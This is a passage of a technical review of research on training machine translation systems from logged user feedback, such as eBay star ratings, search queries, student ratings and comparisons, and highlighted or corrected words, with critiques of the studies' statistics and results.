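A log could also help a company decide whether to release a new system. Companies usually run an A/B test, in which a random share of users gets the new system while the others keep the old one. Such tests take time and can cover only a few systems. A company could use estimates from a log to compare many systems at once, without exposing users to any of them.

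This requires known propensities below 1, so Lawrence and colleagues assumed that the company would show randomly drawn translations to a small share of its users. They simulated this with 10,000 sentences and tried to predict the BLEU score of the system tuned on references. The table shows the average errors over five such logs.

| Method | Error on TED | Error on news |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted propensity scoring | 4.00 too high | 7.78 too low |
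| With reward estimator, c = 1 | 7.98 too high | 6.63 too high |
| With reward estimator, c from data | 6.07 too high | 0.95 too high |

The tuned system was only about 2.8 BLEU points better than the old one. Five of the six errors are larger than that, so these estimates could not reliably show which system was better. Even the most accurate method on news had a standard deviation of 2.33 points between logs. Part of the error may arise because the methods estimate the reward of translations sampled from the new system, while the true score was for its most probable translations. Lawrence and colleagues blame the random forest for the overestimates, but the method without it was also 4 points too high on TED talks.

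They conclude that standard evaluation from logs is "applicable" to statistical translation, which seems too strong given errors this large. A company would still need reference translations or an A/B test before releasing a new system.

### Whether varied inputs can replace exploration

Lawrence and colleagues conjecture that learning from deterministic logs works because the source sentences vary. The German word "Schloss" can mean "castle" or "lock". A system that always shows its most probable translation might still choose "castle" in a sentence about the Middle Ages and "lock" in one about bicycles. Both words therefore receive scores in many contexts across the log, even though the system never tried two translations of the same sentence. Each English word also appears in many translations, some good and some bad, and the learner can compare their scores.

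Research in other fields gives some support to this idea. In 2011, Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li found in online advertising experiments that variation in users and pages provided some exploration. A system that always showed the advertisement it predicted to be best did better than random choice, though not as well as one that explored deliberately. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves that with two options and sufficiently varied contexts, an algorithm that never explores can learn at the optimal rate.

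The proof doesn't extend to translation logs. It covers a choice between two options, made by an algorithm that keeps updating its estimates, so its choices can change as it learns. Translation has vastly more options, and the system that produces a log stays the same throughout. If that system always translates "Schloss" as "castle", the log contains no score for "lock", even if it includes many sentences about bicycles. Varied inputs therefore help least with a system's most consistent mistakes, which are the ones a company would most like to correct. Lawrence herself calls the argument an "intuitive sketch".

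The conjecture is most convincing for the kind of system used in these experiments, which had only 12 adjustable weights for TED talks and 14 for news. Each weight affects every translation, so a score for one sentence provides information about all the others. If fluent translations tend to score well throughout the log, the system can give more weight to fluency even if the log contains no alternative translations of any particular sentence. A neural network has millions of weights and can learn to treat different words differently, so there is much more that the log might not cover.

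Kreutzer later used these objectives with neural systems, in simulations and on star ratings from eBay users. In a simulation with the same French-English news data, the reweighted objective left the BLEU score unchanged at about 27.5. The doubly controlled objective raised it to 28.20, about the same as online learning (28.02), but closed only 13% of the gap to tuning on references (32.48). This suggests that a neural system needs the estimator's predictions for unlogged translations. The simulation isn't a clean test of the conjecture, however, because Kreutzer could reweight only within small batches, which Lawrence found worked worse than no reweighting in another task.

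### Human feedback on database queries

Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, trained a neural network on logged human feedback, though for semantic parsing (turning a question into a database query) rather than translation. The questions were about places in OpenStreetMap, a public map database. Few people can read its queries, so an interface turned each query into short statements, naming for example the town or the kind of place, and nine recruited users marked each statement as right or wrong. They judged 995 queries, averaging 16.4 seconds per query. Each statement corresponded to particular words in the query, so the network could learn from the correct parts of a wrong query. With this training, the F1 score of its answers, which combines precision and recall, rose from 57.45 to 58.44. Ordinary training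 on the 531 queries that users had marked as entirely correct reached 57.79. With simulated feedback on all 22,765 logged questions, the first method reached 64.41 and ordinary training 63.22. Recalculating the reweighting denominator over the whole log after every small batch would have been too slow, so Lawrence and Riezler did so only four times per pass. Between recalculations the denominator is constant, so it changes the size of the updates but no longer subtracts the average reward. This did little harm because the rewards were all 0 or 1, and with such rewards even plain propensity matching never reinforces an output marked as wrong.

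## Star ratings and search clicks from eBay users

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) was the first study to train a neural translation system on feedback from real users. It used two kinds of feedback from eBay's logs: the stars that shoppers gave to Spanish translations of English product titles, and the words that shoppers typed into the search box before clicking on a product. Training on the stars did not improve the system. Training on the search words made it use more of the shoppers' vocabulary but barely changed its BLEU score. The largest gain in the study, about six BLEU points, came from training on the logged translations and ignoring the feedback.

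### How shoppers rated titles

Sellers write eBay's product titles themselves, and Badeka points out in *Types of Content at eBay* that such text often contains typos and words that aren't in any dictionary. Most titles are strings of keywords, such as "New Bicycle Vibration Code Moped Lock Bike Cycling Security Alarm Sound Lock", and it is hard to say what a correct translation of that would be.

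When shoppers on eBay's Spanish site moved the mouse over a translated title, they saw the English original and were asked to rate the translation on a five-star scale. eBay did not explain what the stars meant. eBay reported that its translation systems handled more than eight billion requests a day, so even a tiny share of shoppers could supply many ratings.

The log for English to Spanish contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Two thirds of the titles had only one rating, and Kreutzer and colleagues averaged the ratings for each of the others. They write that half of the titles had five stars, though their data table lists 40,064 such titles, which is 58%. Kreutzer later explained that the researchers received only combined ratings for each title, so they could not correct for shoppers who were always harsh or always generous.

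The rated translations came from the production system that eBay shoppers used. Working offline, the researchers trained a separate neural system that they had pre-trained on parliamentary debates, film subtitles and other public text. Shoppers did not see the new system's output.

### Checking the stars against expert ratings

Before using the shoppers' ratings, the researchers tested whether those ratings measured translation quality. Three bilingual annotators, whom the paper calls experts, also rated 1,000 of the titles. Unlike the shoppers, they had written instructions to give one or two stars to a translation that lost important information, three to one that lost only minor information, and four to one that kept everything, or five if it was also fluent.

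The experts hardly agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.12. It compares the observed agreement P with the agreement C that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement were 30%, a kappa of 0.12 would mean that two experts chose the same number of stars 38% of the time. Fleiss' kappa somewhat understates agreement on star ratings, because it treats four stars against five as the same amount of disagreement as one against five.

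The experts' average ratings were also unrelated to the shoppers', with a rank correlation of −0.05 (1 would mean that both groups ranked the titles in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated). Noise in the experts' ratings would weaken any correlation, but probably not this much. If kappa is a rough guide to the reliability of one expert's ratings, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.29, and a perfect measure of quality would still correlate with it at about 0.54.

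Three other annotators then judged whether they agreed with 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings. A majority agreed with 42.3% of them. This was an easier task, with an inter-annotator agreement (kappa) of 0.45. The annotators tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. This is only weak evidence that the five-star ratings were sound, because the same pattern would appear if most translations were decent and shoppers chose stars at random. The high ratings would then usually be right by chance.

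The paper illustrates the disagreement with a title for bean seeds, "BEAN BUSH THREE COLOURS: YELLOW BERGGOLD, PURPLE KING AND GREEN TOP CROP". The production system translated it as "Bean Bush tres colores: Amarillo Berggold, púrpura y verde Top Crop King". Shoppers gave the translation an average of 1.0 stars, and the experts gave it 4.66. The other annotators judged the shoppers' rating incorrect.

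The shoppers' rating seems reasonable. The translation leaves "Bean Bush" in English, so someone who reads only Spanish would not learn that the product is beans. It also moves "King" from the purple variety to the green one. Under the experts' instructions, a translation that leaves out important information deserves two stars at most. The paper's example of agreement has a similar problem. The Spanish title for a phone charger omits the words "Universal 4in1 Dual USB", which should have limited it to three stars, but the experts averaged 4.33. The audit therefore shows that shoppers and experts disagreed, but it is weaker evidence that the shoppers were wrong.

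Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that shoppers might be rating the product, its picture or the whole experience of buying it instead of the translation, and that some might give false ratings out of malice. Shoppers who did rate the translation might care about how naturally it read or whether it was accurate, and the log does not show which. A shopper who knows little English could judge only how naturally it read.

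### Learning from the stars

The researchers trained the new system on the star ratings with the reweighted and doubly controlled objectives for learning from logs, subtracting average rewards in both. As a check, they repeated the reweighted training with shuffled ratings, so that each translation got another title's rating. They also ran a simulation on 62,162 titles with reference translations, using sentence-BLEU as the rating.

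| Training | BLEU with star ratings | BLEU with simulated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 28.38 | 28.38 |
| Reweighted | 28.19 | 30.19 |
| Reweighted, ratings shuffled | 28.19 | 28.20 |
| Doubly controlled | 28.41 | 31.11 |

Real and shuffled star ratings led to the same score, slightly below the starting point. This is stronger evidence than the expert audit that the star ratings were uninformative, because it does not depend on the experts' judgment. In the simulation, shuffling the ratings eliminated a gain of 1.81 points, so the method could learn from this kind of text when the ratings were informative.

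The simulation was also easier because its log contained the new system's own translations, whereas the shoppers had rated the production system's. The reweighted objective can only make logged translations more or less likely, and the new system might rarely have produced the production system's wording anyway. This mismatch may explain part of the difference between the two columns, but no experiment in the study separates its effect from that of the noise in the star ratings.

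The Maryland simulations had suggested that a system can learn from very noisy ratings, but the noise in those ratings averaged out. If eBay users' stars mostly reflected the products and purchases rather than the translations, collecting ten times as many would not have helped.

### Higher estimated reward, worse translations

The doubly controlled learner had a more serious problem than a lack of progress. It needs a reward estimator to score translations that no shopper rated. Kreutzer and colleagues used a small neural network that reads the source and the translation in windows of 2 to 15 words and outputs one score. They trained it on 62,470 rated titles and tested it on the other 6,942.

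The correlation between the estimator's predictions and the shoppers' ratings was 0.12, so the predictions explained about 1.5% of the variation. An estimator of the same design reached 0.88 when it predicted sentence-BLEU. Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the distribution of the star ratings. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict values near the average, which works for scores with a bell-shaped distribution but not for ratings that cluster at five stars.

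Kreutzer later tested the estimator by deliberately damaging translations. On a scale of 0 to 100, it gave the new system's translations an average of 53.93 before any learning from feedback. Shuffling the words of each translation cut BLEU to 4.87 but lowered the average estimate by only 0.6. Replacing the translations with the untranslated English titles raised the estimate slightly. Empty translations still scored 28.89, more than half the average for the undamaged translations.

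During training, the system drew five translations of each title and was trained to favour those with higher estimated rewards. An estimator that hardly responds to word order gives the system almost no incentive to keep words in order, and one that gives higher rewards to translations containing English words encourages it to leave those words untranslated. Training raised the estimated reward by 1.49 points, but the translation error rate (TER) also rose, from 57.58 to 64.25. TER is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, per 100 words of the reference, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a phrase. The system's output therefore needed nearly seven more edits per 100 words after training.

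BLEU stayed about the same, at 28.41. The paper shows none of this system's translations, so the reason is unclear. The outputs may have become longer. Extra words can remove BLEU's brevity penalty even if many are wrong, whereas TER counts each wrong word as an error.

A company that watched only the estimated reward would have released this system. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that one should not optimise such a signal directly. The same method gained 2.73 BLEU points in the simulation, where the estimator was accurate, so the problem was what the estimator had learned from the star ratings. Kreutzer suggests that it might have worked better to train the estimator to tell good translations from bad ones instead of predicting the number of stars. In a 2020 review of learning from logs, Kreutzer and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet quantified the bias that reward estimators can introduce.

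### The gain from ignoring the ratings

The researchers also tried a much simpler approach, training the new system to imitate the production system's translations as if they were references. Ordinary maximum likelihood training on all the rated titles raised BLEU from 28.38 to 31.98. A mixed method, which added a second objective, did better. For that objective, the system sampled five translations of each title and received a sentence-BLEU score for each, computed against the production system's translation.

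| Logged translations used with the mixed method | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| None (before learning) | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| All | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| Only those with five stars | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| A random selection of the same size | 34.16 | 48.12 |

The three trained systems do not differ significantly in BLEU. Selecting translations by star rating was no better than using all of them, and at most slightly better than selecting them at random. The six-point gain therefore came from training on product titles translated in the style of eBay's own system, not from the shoppers' ratings.

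The comparison with a random selection is not very sensitive, because 55% of the random titles also had five stars. Comparing training on five-star titles with training on an equal number of low-rated ones would have been a more sensitive test, and the log contained more than 29,000 titles with fewer than five stars. Still, this result and the one with shuffled ratings give little reason to think that the stars contributed anything.

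Training on the production system's output worked about as well as training on human translations. The same mixed method reached 34.79 BLEU with 62,162 titles and their reference translations, only 0.3 points more than with the production system's output. This is useful for a company that wants to replace an old system and has no reference translations. It does not show that the replacement would be better, because a system that imitates another learns its mistakes too. Kreutzer and colleagues give no BLEU score for the production system, so the paper does not show whether any of the new systems would have improved the titles shoppers saw.

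In a second eBay paper, *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018) trained an English-Spanish system on its own translations of 1.5 million sentences from eBay, with no feedback and no better system to imitate. Its BLEU score rose from 32.7 to 35.6. Any study of training on rated translations needs this kind of comparison, because otherwise the effect of the text is easy to mistake for an effect of the ratings.

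### The words shoppers searched for

The other signal came from eBay's search engine. When a Spanish shopper typed a query, eBay translated it into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored the query and the title, along with their translations.

The researchers assumed that shoppers really want what they search for and will be happiest with a title that contains their search words. A dictionary translation may not use those words. eBay's *Machine Translation*, an article on search queries, gives the example of the Russian word "шапка". It means "hat", but shoppers who type it are picturing a beanie, so a search for "hat" brings up many products they don't want.

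Errors in translating the query could make the signal misleading, so the researchers dropped cases where the query was the same in both languages or where more than 90% of the words in the translated query were missing from the English title. This left 164,065 clicked titles, 15% of the original collection.

The reward depends on how well a title's translation matches the shopper's search query. Clicks only determined which titles the researchers used, since every title in the log had a click. Because the query is known, a program can score any translation of the title, including those that no shopper saw, so this is strictly speaking no longer bandit feedback. The query in effect serves as a small part of a reference translation, which the shopper provided unintentionally.

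The paper calls the match between a title and a query "recall", and prints this formula for a translated title y of T words and a query q:

recall(y,q) = (1/T) Σ match(yₜ,q)

Here match is 1 if the word yₜ occurs in the query and 0 otherwise. The formula divides by the length of the title, so it gives the share of the title's words that occur in the query. But recall should be the share of the query's words that occur in the title, and the paper's example uses that definition. In the example, the query is "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), and the translated title contains "bicicleta" but uses "cerradura", another word for lock, instead of "candado". The paper gives this a recall of 0.5 because the title contains one of the two query words.

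The printed formula gives 0.125, because the title has 16 words and "bicicleta" occurs twice. In her thesis, Kreutzer divides by the length of the query instead, but still sums over the words of the title. That gives 2/2, a perfect score, even though the title doesn't contain "candado". The example's 0.5 results only if each query word is counted once.

The confusion probably had little effect on training, which used the match for each word separately. Training rewarded the words in a sampled translation that shoppers had used, so there was no need to infer which part of a title deserved the reward. As printed, the training objective multiplies the rewards of all the words, so a single word not in the query would reduce the whole title's reward to zero. The experiments presumably used a less strict formula. Because this reward alone would teach the system to output only query words, the researchers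 combined it with ordinary training on the logged translations.

Near matches also counted, to allow for typos and different word forms. A word matched if changing fewer than three letters would turn it into a word from the query, with a higher limit for long words. This rule is loose for short words, so "rojo" (red) would match a search for "ropa" (clothes).

### How much the search words added

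The researchers tested query recall on 2,000 other titles from the search log. The system does not see the query when it translates a title, so it can score well only by learning which words shoppers generally prefer. The table compares the system trained with the query reward to systems that used the mixed method described above, without shopper feedback.

| System | BLEU | TER | Query recall |
|---|---|---|---|
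| Before learning | 28.38 | 57.58 | 45.96 |
| Trained on reference translations | 34.79 | 48.56 | 51.89 |
| Trained on logged translations of rated titles | 34.47 | 47.97 | 62.92 |
| Trained on logged translations of clicked titles | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.21 |
| Trained on clicked titles with query reward | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.12 |
| Production system | not reported | not reported | 65.33 |

Query recall rose by 22 points in total, from 45.96 to 68.12. (The paper's text gives the rise as 12 points, which doesn't match its table.) Training on the logged translations of clicked titles accounts for 17 of the 22 points, and the query reward accounts for the other five.

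The reward added only 0.13 BLEU points to a gain of 6.01. A caption in the 2018 paper implies that this difference is significant, but Kreutzer's thesis reports that it is not. TER improved by about one point, more than the variation between runs, which suggests a small real improvement.

Selecting titles by clicks made almost no difference either. The system that learned from the rated titles, which were unconnected to the search log, had nearly the same query recall as the one that learned from clicked titles, and both had far higher recall than the system trained on reference translations. The production system evidently already used much of the shoppers' vocabulary, and any system that imitated it learned that vocabulary too. Keeping only the 61,965 translations that contained every word of the query did not raise BLEU compared with a random selection of the same size.

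The five-point gain from the query reward is still the best evidence in the study that a translation system can learn from user behaviour. It put the new system above the production system, which imitation alone could not have done. The comparison may even favour the production system, since shoppers had clicked on its translations and were probably more likely to click when they recognised their own words.

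But the system was both trained and tested on matching query words. Kreutzer and colleagues neither asked people to compare the translations nor measured whether shoppers bought more. They also did not repeat the training with shuffled queries, a check that had been informative for the star ratings.

The published examples include both improvements and errors. In a title for surgical equipment, the reward led the system to translate "attachment" as "accesorio" (accessory) instead of "adjuntos" (email attachments). In a title for make-up brushes, the system had translated the brushes as "galletas de maquillaje" (make-up biscuits) before training. Afterward it used "brochas" (brushes), as the shoppers had, but translated the cosmetic "foundation" as "fundación" (a charitable foundation). In a title for plastic shoe boxes, it added "para" (for) from a query but dropped the word for "women".

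### What eBay and others did next

Petrushkov and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the study of stars and searches, drew the conclusion that ordinary users are not qualified to rate whole sentences. They proposed asking users to highlight the part of a translation that was correct. The system would then train on its own translation, but only on the highlighted words:

Σ wₜ log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x)

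The weight wₜ is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other. Like the query reward, this gives credit to particular words.

They had no data from real users, so they simulated the highlighting by marking the longest sequence of words that a translation shared with its reference. On eBay's English-Spanish data, training on these highlights reached 38.8 BLEU, compared with 35.6 for training on the system's own translations without feedback. Simulated ratings of whole sentences reached 36.2 at best. When 10% of the highlighted words were wrong, the score fell to 38.1, and when half were wrong, the feedback gave no benefit. A test with real shoppers would have to show that they are willing to highlight words and that their error rate stays well below half.

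Kreutzer and colleagues planned to update eBay's production system regularly with batches of user behaviour, mainly to improve its translations of rare and ambiguous words. It is unclear whether they did. eBay had switched off the star ratings by the time Kreutzer finished her thesis in 2020. It later developed its own large language models, and *LiLiuM* (2024) reports that they translated better than Meta's LLaMA-2.

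Another online marketplace, AliExpress, used clicks to improve the translation of search queries. *Exploiting Neural Query Translation into Cross Lingual Information Retrieval* (2020) assumes that a translated query is probably good if many shoppers click on its results or buy something. The AliExpress researchers used these clicks and purchases to collect pairs of queries and translations, then trained a neural system on the pairs in the ordinary way, without a reward.

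## Studies with recruited raters

After eBay's star ratings failed, it was still unclear whether people could judge translations consistently enough to train a system. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* tested this in 2018 with university students. Training on their ratings of 800 translations raised a neural system from 27.0 to 28.1 BLEU. Later studies asked people to mark the right or wrong words in a translation. This takes much less time than correcting the translation and led to similar gains.

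### Rating and comparing the same translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler translated German sentences from TED talks into English with two neural systems, a general one and one also trained on TED references. They kept sentences of moderate length and selected the 400 pairs of translations that differed most in chrF while being similar in length. The chrF score automatically measures how much a translation's character sequences overlap with those of the reference.

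Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen students saw the same translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". All were fluent in both languages, and none saw the reference translations. The instructions did not define a good translation. A quarter of the material appeared twice, so the researchers could check whether students agreed with their own earlier judgments.

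### Krippendorff's alpha and standardised ratings

The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For star ratings, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same translation. Dₑ is the average squared difference over all pairs of ratings in the data. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if two ratings of one translation differ as much as two ratings picked at random. Unlike the kappa in the eBay study, alpha takes the size of each disagreement into account. For the comparisons, the researchers used a version of alpha for ordered categories.

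Raters who agree about quality can still have a low alpha if one of them is stricter. In this invented example, two raters score four translations:

| Translation | Rater 1, stars | Rater 2, stars | Rater 1, standardised | Rater 2, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1.41 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1.41 | 0 |

For the raw star ratings, Dₒ is 4.5 and Dₑ is 3.43, so alpha is −0.31. This means agreement is worse than chance, even though both raters think A is the worst. Standardising subtracts each rater's average (2 for the first, 4 for the second) and divides by their standard deviation (0.71 for both), which raises alpha to 0.56. The remaining disagreement is real, because the raters differ on whether C or D is best.

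Standardising works only if the raters saw translations of similar quality. Otherwise a rater who happened to get bad translations would look strict.

### How consistent the students were

| Alpha | Star ratings | Standardised ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Each rater with themselves, on average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between raters, without inconsistent raters | | 0.51 | 0.39 |
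| Between raters, without disputed items | | 0.32 | 0.35 |

All of these values are low. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.8.

Star ratings and comparisons were about equally reliable. Students were more consistent with themselves when comparing translations than when rating them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16), and with only 30 raters the test could easily have missed a real difference. Raters agreed with each other slightly more on standardised star ratings than on comparisons, which can't be standardised because they have no scale.

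The larger lead of ratings over comparisons after dropping inconsistent raters is weak evidence for ratings, because Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler chose a different cut-off for each task after looking at the data. They kept eight of the sixteen students who rated translations and five of the fourteen who compared them. Dropping the items that raters disagreed about also raises agreement almost by definition.

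The most disputed ratings show why it is hard to give a translation a single score. One German passage said that listeners should find out how they would survive, and that most players of a game had kept the habits they learned in it. The system translated only the first part, as "Find out how you would survive." The translation is fluent but omits half the content, and the students' ratings of it varied widely. The students said that weighing different kinds of errors against each other was the hardest part of rating.

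The students found it easy to compare two translations when one contained an obvious blunder. For example, all of them preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities". Comparing was hard when the translations were similar or similarly bad, and some of these pairs split the students eight to six. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), the students scored comparing translations at 5.7 on average and rating them at 4.8.

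### Two reward estimators

Eight hundred translations are very few for training a neural system, so Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler trained two neural reward estimators that could score any number of new translations.

The first estimator learned from the star ratings by regression. The researchers standardised the ratings, averaged them over the students and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error between these ratings, r, and the estimator's predictions, r̂:

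(1/n) Σ (r − r̂)²

The other estimator learned from the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It turns the rewards of two translations into a probability that people prefer the first:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = exp r̂(y₁) / [exp r̂(y₁) + exp r̂(y₂)]

If Q is the share of raters who preferred a given translation, the loss is

−(1/n) Σ [Q(y₁ ≻ y₂) log P(y₁ ≻ y₂) + Q(y₂ ≻ y₁) log P(y₂ ≻ y₁)]

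Suppose the estimator gives two translations rewards of 0.8 and 0.3. The model then predicts that 62% of people prefer the first. If 75% of the students preferred it and the rest chose the second, training widens the gap between the rewards until it reaches 1.1, where the prediction is also 75%.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler tested both estimators on 1,314 other translations by comparing their rankings with rankings by TER, an edit-based error rate. A good translation has a low TER, so a perfect match would give a rank correlation of −1. The rating-based estimator reached −0.22 and the preference-based one −0.13. Both correlations are weak, and the researchers concluded that ratings are more useful than preferences for estimating quality.

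This comparison put the preference-based estimator at a disadvantage in two ways. It was trained on 400 pairs, while the other estimator was trained on 800 scored translations. More importantly, the test ranked translations of different sentences together, but the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two translations of the same sentence. Adding 5 to the reward of every translation of one sentence would leave the loss unchanged, so the estimator never learns whether a translation of one sentence is better than a translation of another.

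The students' inconsistency probably didn't cause the gap. Estimators trained on simulated feedback showed the same pattern, with −0.26 for ratings and −0.13 for preferences. But the simulated preferences were very weak. Under the paper's formula, a translation with a sentence-BLEU of 0.5 beats one with 0.3 only 55% of the time.

### Training the translation system

To improve the general system, the researchers sampled five translations of each TED sentence from it and trained it to favour those with higher estimated rewards. They used a low temperature to keep the samples close to the system's usual output, because an estimator trained on so few examples is unlikely to score unusual translations accurately. For comparison, they also trained the system on the logged translations and their ratings without an estimator.

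| Source of the reward | BLEU, simulated feedback | BLEU, students' feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (before learning) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Logged scores, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Preference-based estimator | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Rating-based estimator | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Simulated score for every draw | 32.5 | |

All the gains are statistically significant. Tuning on TED references gained up to 7 points. The rating-based estimator achieved about 16% of that gain, and unlimited simulated rewards achieved nearly 80%.

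The two columns are almost identical, which suggests that the students' inconsistency did little harm, because their ratings were averaged. If one rater's scores have reliability α, the average of k raters has a reliability of approximately kα / [1 + (k − 1)α]. With 16 raters and an alpha of 0.28, the reliability is 0.86. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters raises it only slightly, to 0.89, and training on their ratings alone also led to 28.1 BLEU. Most titles rated by eBay shoppers had only one rating, so averaging could not reduce the inconsistency there.

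### Whether 800 ratings are enough

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler present the gain as proof that a small amount of fairly reliable feedback is enough. The students rated 800 translations but gave far more than 800 ratings. The eight-to-six splits show that all fourteen students judged those pairs, and the sixteen others probably also rated everything, which with the repeats makes 16,000 ratings, or about 44 hours of work at ten seconds each.

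The estimators also learned from 90,000 translations that people had not rated, nine for each of 10,000 general sentences. These were scored with sentence-BLEU and made up about four fifths of the training examples. Using them is reasonable, because anyone with a pre-trained system already has general reference translations. But the paper includes no estimator trained only on the automatic scores, and none trained on shuffled ratings, a check that was very informative on the eBay data. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the students' ratings.

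The experiment also relied on TED references, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. One of the two systems that produced the rated translations had trained on them, and the researchers used them to find pairs with large differences in quality. A company without references could do neither, so its raters would mostly see translations of similar quality from one system. These are harder to judge and probably less useful for training an estimator.

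The study evaluated the improved systems only with automatic measures. BLEU, METEOR and BEER gave consistent results, but nobody asked the students whether the new translations were better. The study is good evidence that carefully collected ratings can be about as useful as simulated ones, but much weaker evidence that 800 of them would be enough.

### Newer evidence on rating and comparing

Later research broadly supports the finding that rating and comparing are about equally reliable. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professional translators judge the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and simply choosing the better of two. Before computing alpha, the researchers converted all the results into a preference for one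 translation or a tie.

| Alpha between raters | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Marking errors in two, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Raters, even professionals, were hardly more reliable when they only chose the better of two translations than when they judged each one separately. Seeing two translations helped more when raters also had to mark the errors. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, whereas raters who only choose have to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. However, choosing alone cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

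Unlike the 2018 study, this one had no star ratings, and its pairs of systems were chosen to be similar in quality, which makes comparing harder. The translators also did the one-at-a-time task a year before the others, so some of the difference may come from experience.

Clear criteria may matter more than the choice between rating and comparing. In *FiRE* (2026), three annotators compared translations on one explicit criterion at a time, such as consistency of style, and their agreement reached kappas of 0.57 to 0.81. Kappas and alphas aren't directly comparable, but this is far above the agreement among the students, who had no criteria. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), when evaluators who knew both languages rated two systems together, their ratings were fairly consistent for one system and varied more for the other.

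The ranking of methods by agreement can depend on whether agreement is measured per document or per segment. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared ways of presenting text to ten professional translators. Showing whole documents produced the highest alpha per document but the lowest per segment. Small differences in alpha, like those between the students' ratings and comparisons, are therefore a poor basis for choosing between methods.

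The other 2018 finding, that ratings are easier to learn from than preferences, has not held up as a general rule. In *ReMedy*, Tan and Monz (2025) trained a translation quality estimator with a Bradley-Terry loss and compared it with COMET-22, a regression model built on the same pre-trained network. Their estimator matched human judgments of which of two systems was better in 85.8% of cases, compared with 82.8% for COMET-22. For individual translations, the figures were 55.4% and 54.5%.

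Tan and Monz built their pairs from existing ratings of translations of the same source instead of asking people to compare translations. This way, people can give ratings while the estimator learns from the order. They also had far more data than the 2018 study, and they added a penalty to keep rewards between −3 and 3. Without the penalty, the estimator kept raising all its rewards, and a version based on another network lost seven points of accuracy. The small data set and the details of training may therefore explain the disappointing result for preferences in 2018.

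### Highlighting the correct words

Even a reliable rating for a whole sentence doesn't show which words are wrong. As one remedy, Petrushkov and co-authors at eBay proposed having users highlight the correct words in a translation, so that the system learns only from those.

Simulated highlights helped less on German-English news than on eBay's data. On news, Petrushkov and colleagues measured 32.3 BLEU with highlights, 31.6 with scores for whole sentences and 31.4 with no feedback. Tuning on reference translations added another two points on news and nearly four on eBay's data.

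Failing to highlight correct words does much less harm than highlighting wrong ones. When the simulated user skipped a quarter of the correct words, the eBay system's BLEU score did not fall. Skipping half lowered it by 0.7 points, no more than highlighting wrong words 10% of the time did. An interface should therefore encourage users to highlight only what they are sure about.

An example from the news data shows how partial credit can help. The German word "vorüber" means "over", as in "the crisis is over", but the system trained without feedback translated that sentence as "The crisis is above all." The word appeared with this meaning nine times in the training text, and the original system had translated it correctly three of those times. Highlights such as "is over" reinforced those three translations, and the new system got the sentence right.

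### Marking errors or correcting them

In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the simulated user with ten people, eight of them students of translation or interpreting. They worked on TED talks translated from English into German. Each person marked wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected the translations of another 100, and used whichever method they preferred for a further 100.

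Correcting took five times as long as marking and twenty times as many clicks and keystrokes per character. The paper's conclusion that marking needs "several orders of magnitude" less effort is an exaggeration. When they had the choice, participants marked 62% of the sentences, but most said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting. Many chose based on the type of error, since marking can't show that a word is missing or that the word order is wrong.

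People who correct a translation also tend to change things that were fine. Editors left only 0.3% of the sentences untouched, while people who marked errors found nothing wrong in 26%. One editor rewrote "Es war ein dicker Wald" (it was a thick forest) as "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald". Replacing "dicker" with "dichten" fixes a real mistake, but the new beginning only makes the sentence longer. Editors also missed errors that read smoothly, such as "Caboano", which the system had written in place of the program name "cadnano".

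To compare the reliability of markings and corrections, Kreutzer and colleagues reduced each annotation to the share of words the rater marked or changed. Alpha between raters was 0.20 for markings and 0.54 for corrections. Raters' agreement with themselves averaged 0.52 for markings and 0.82 for corrections.

The researchers then trained the system on about 1,040 sentences of each kind. For markings, they weighted each correct word 0.5 and each wrong word −0.5, so the system also learned to avoid errors.

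| Training data | BLEU | TER |
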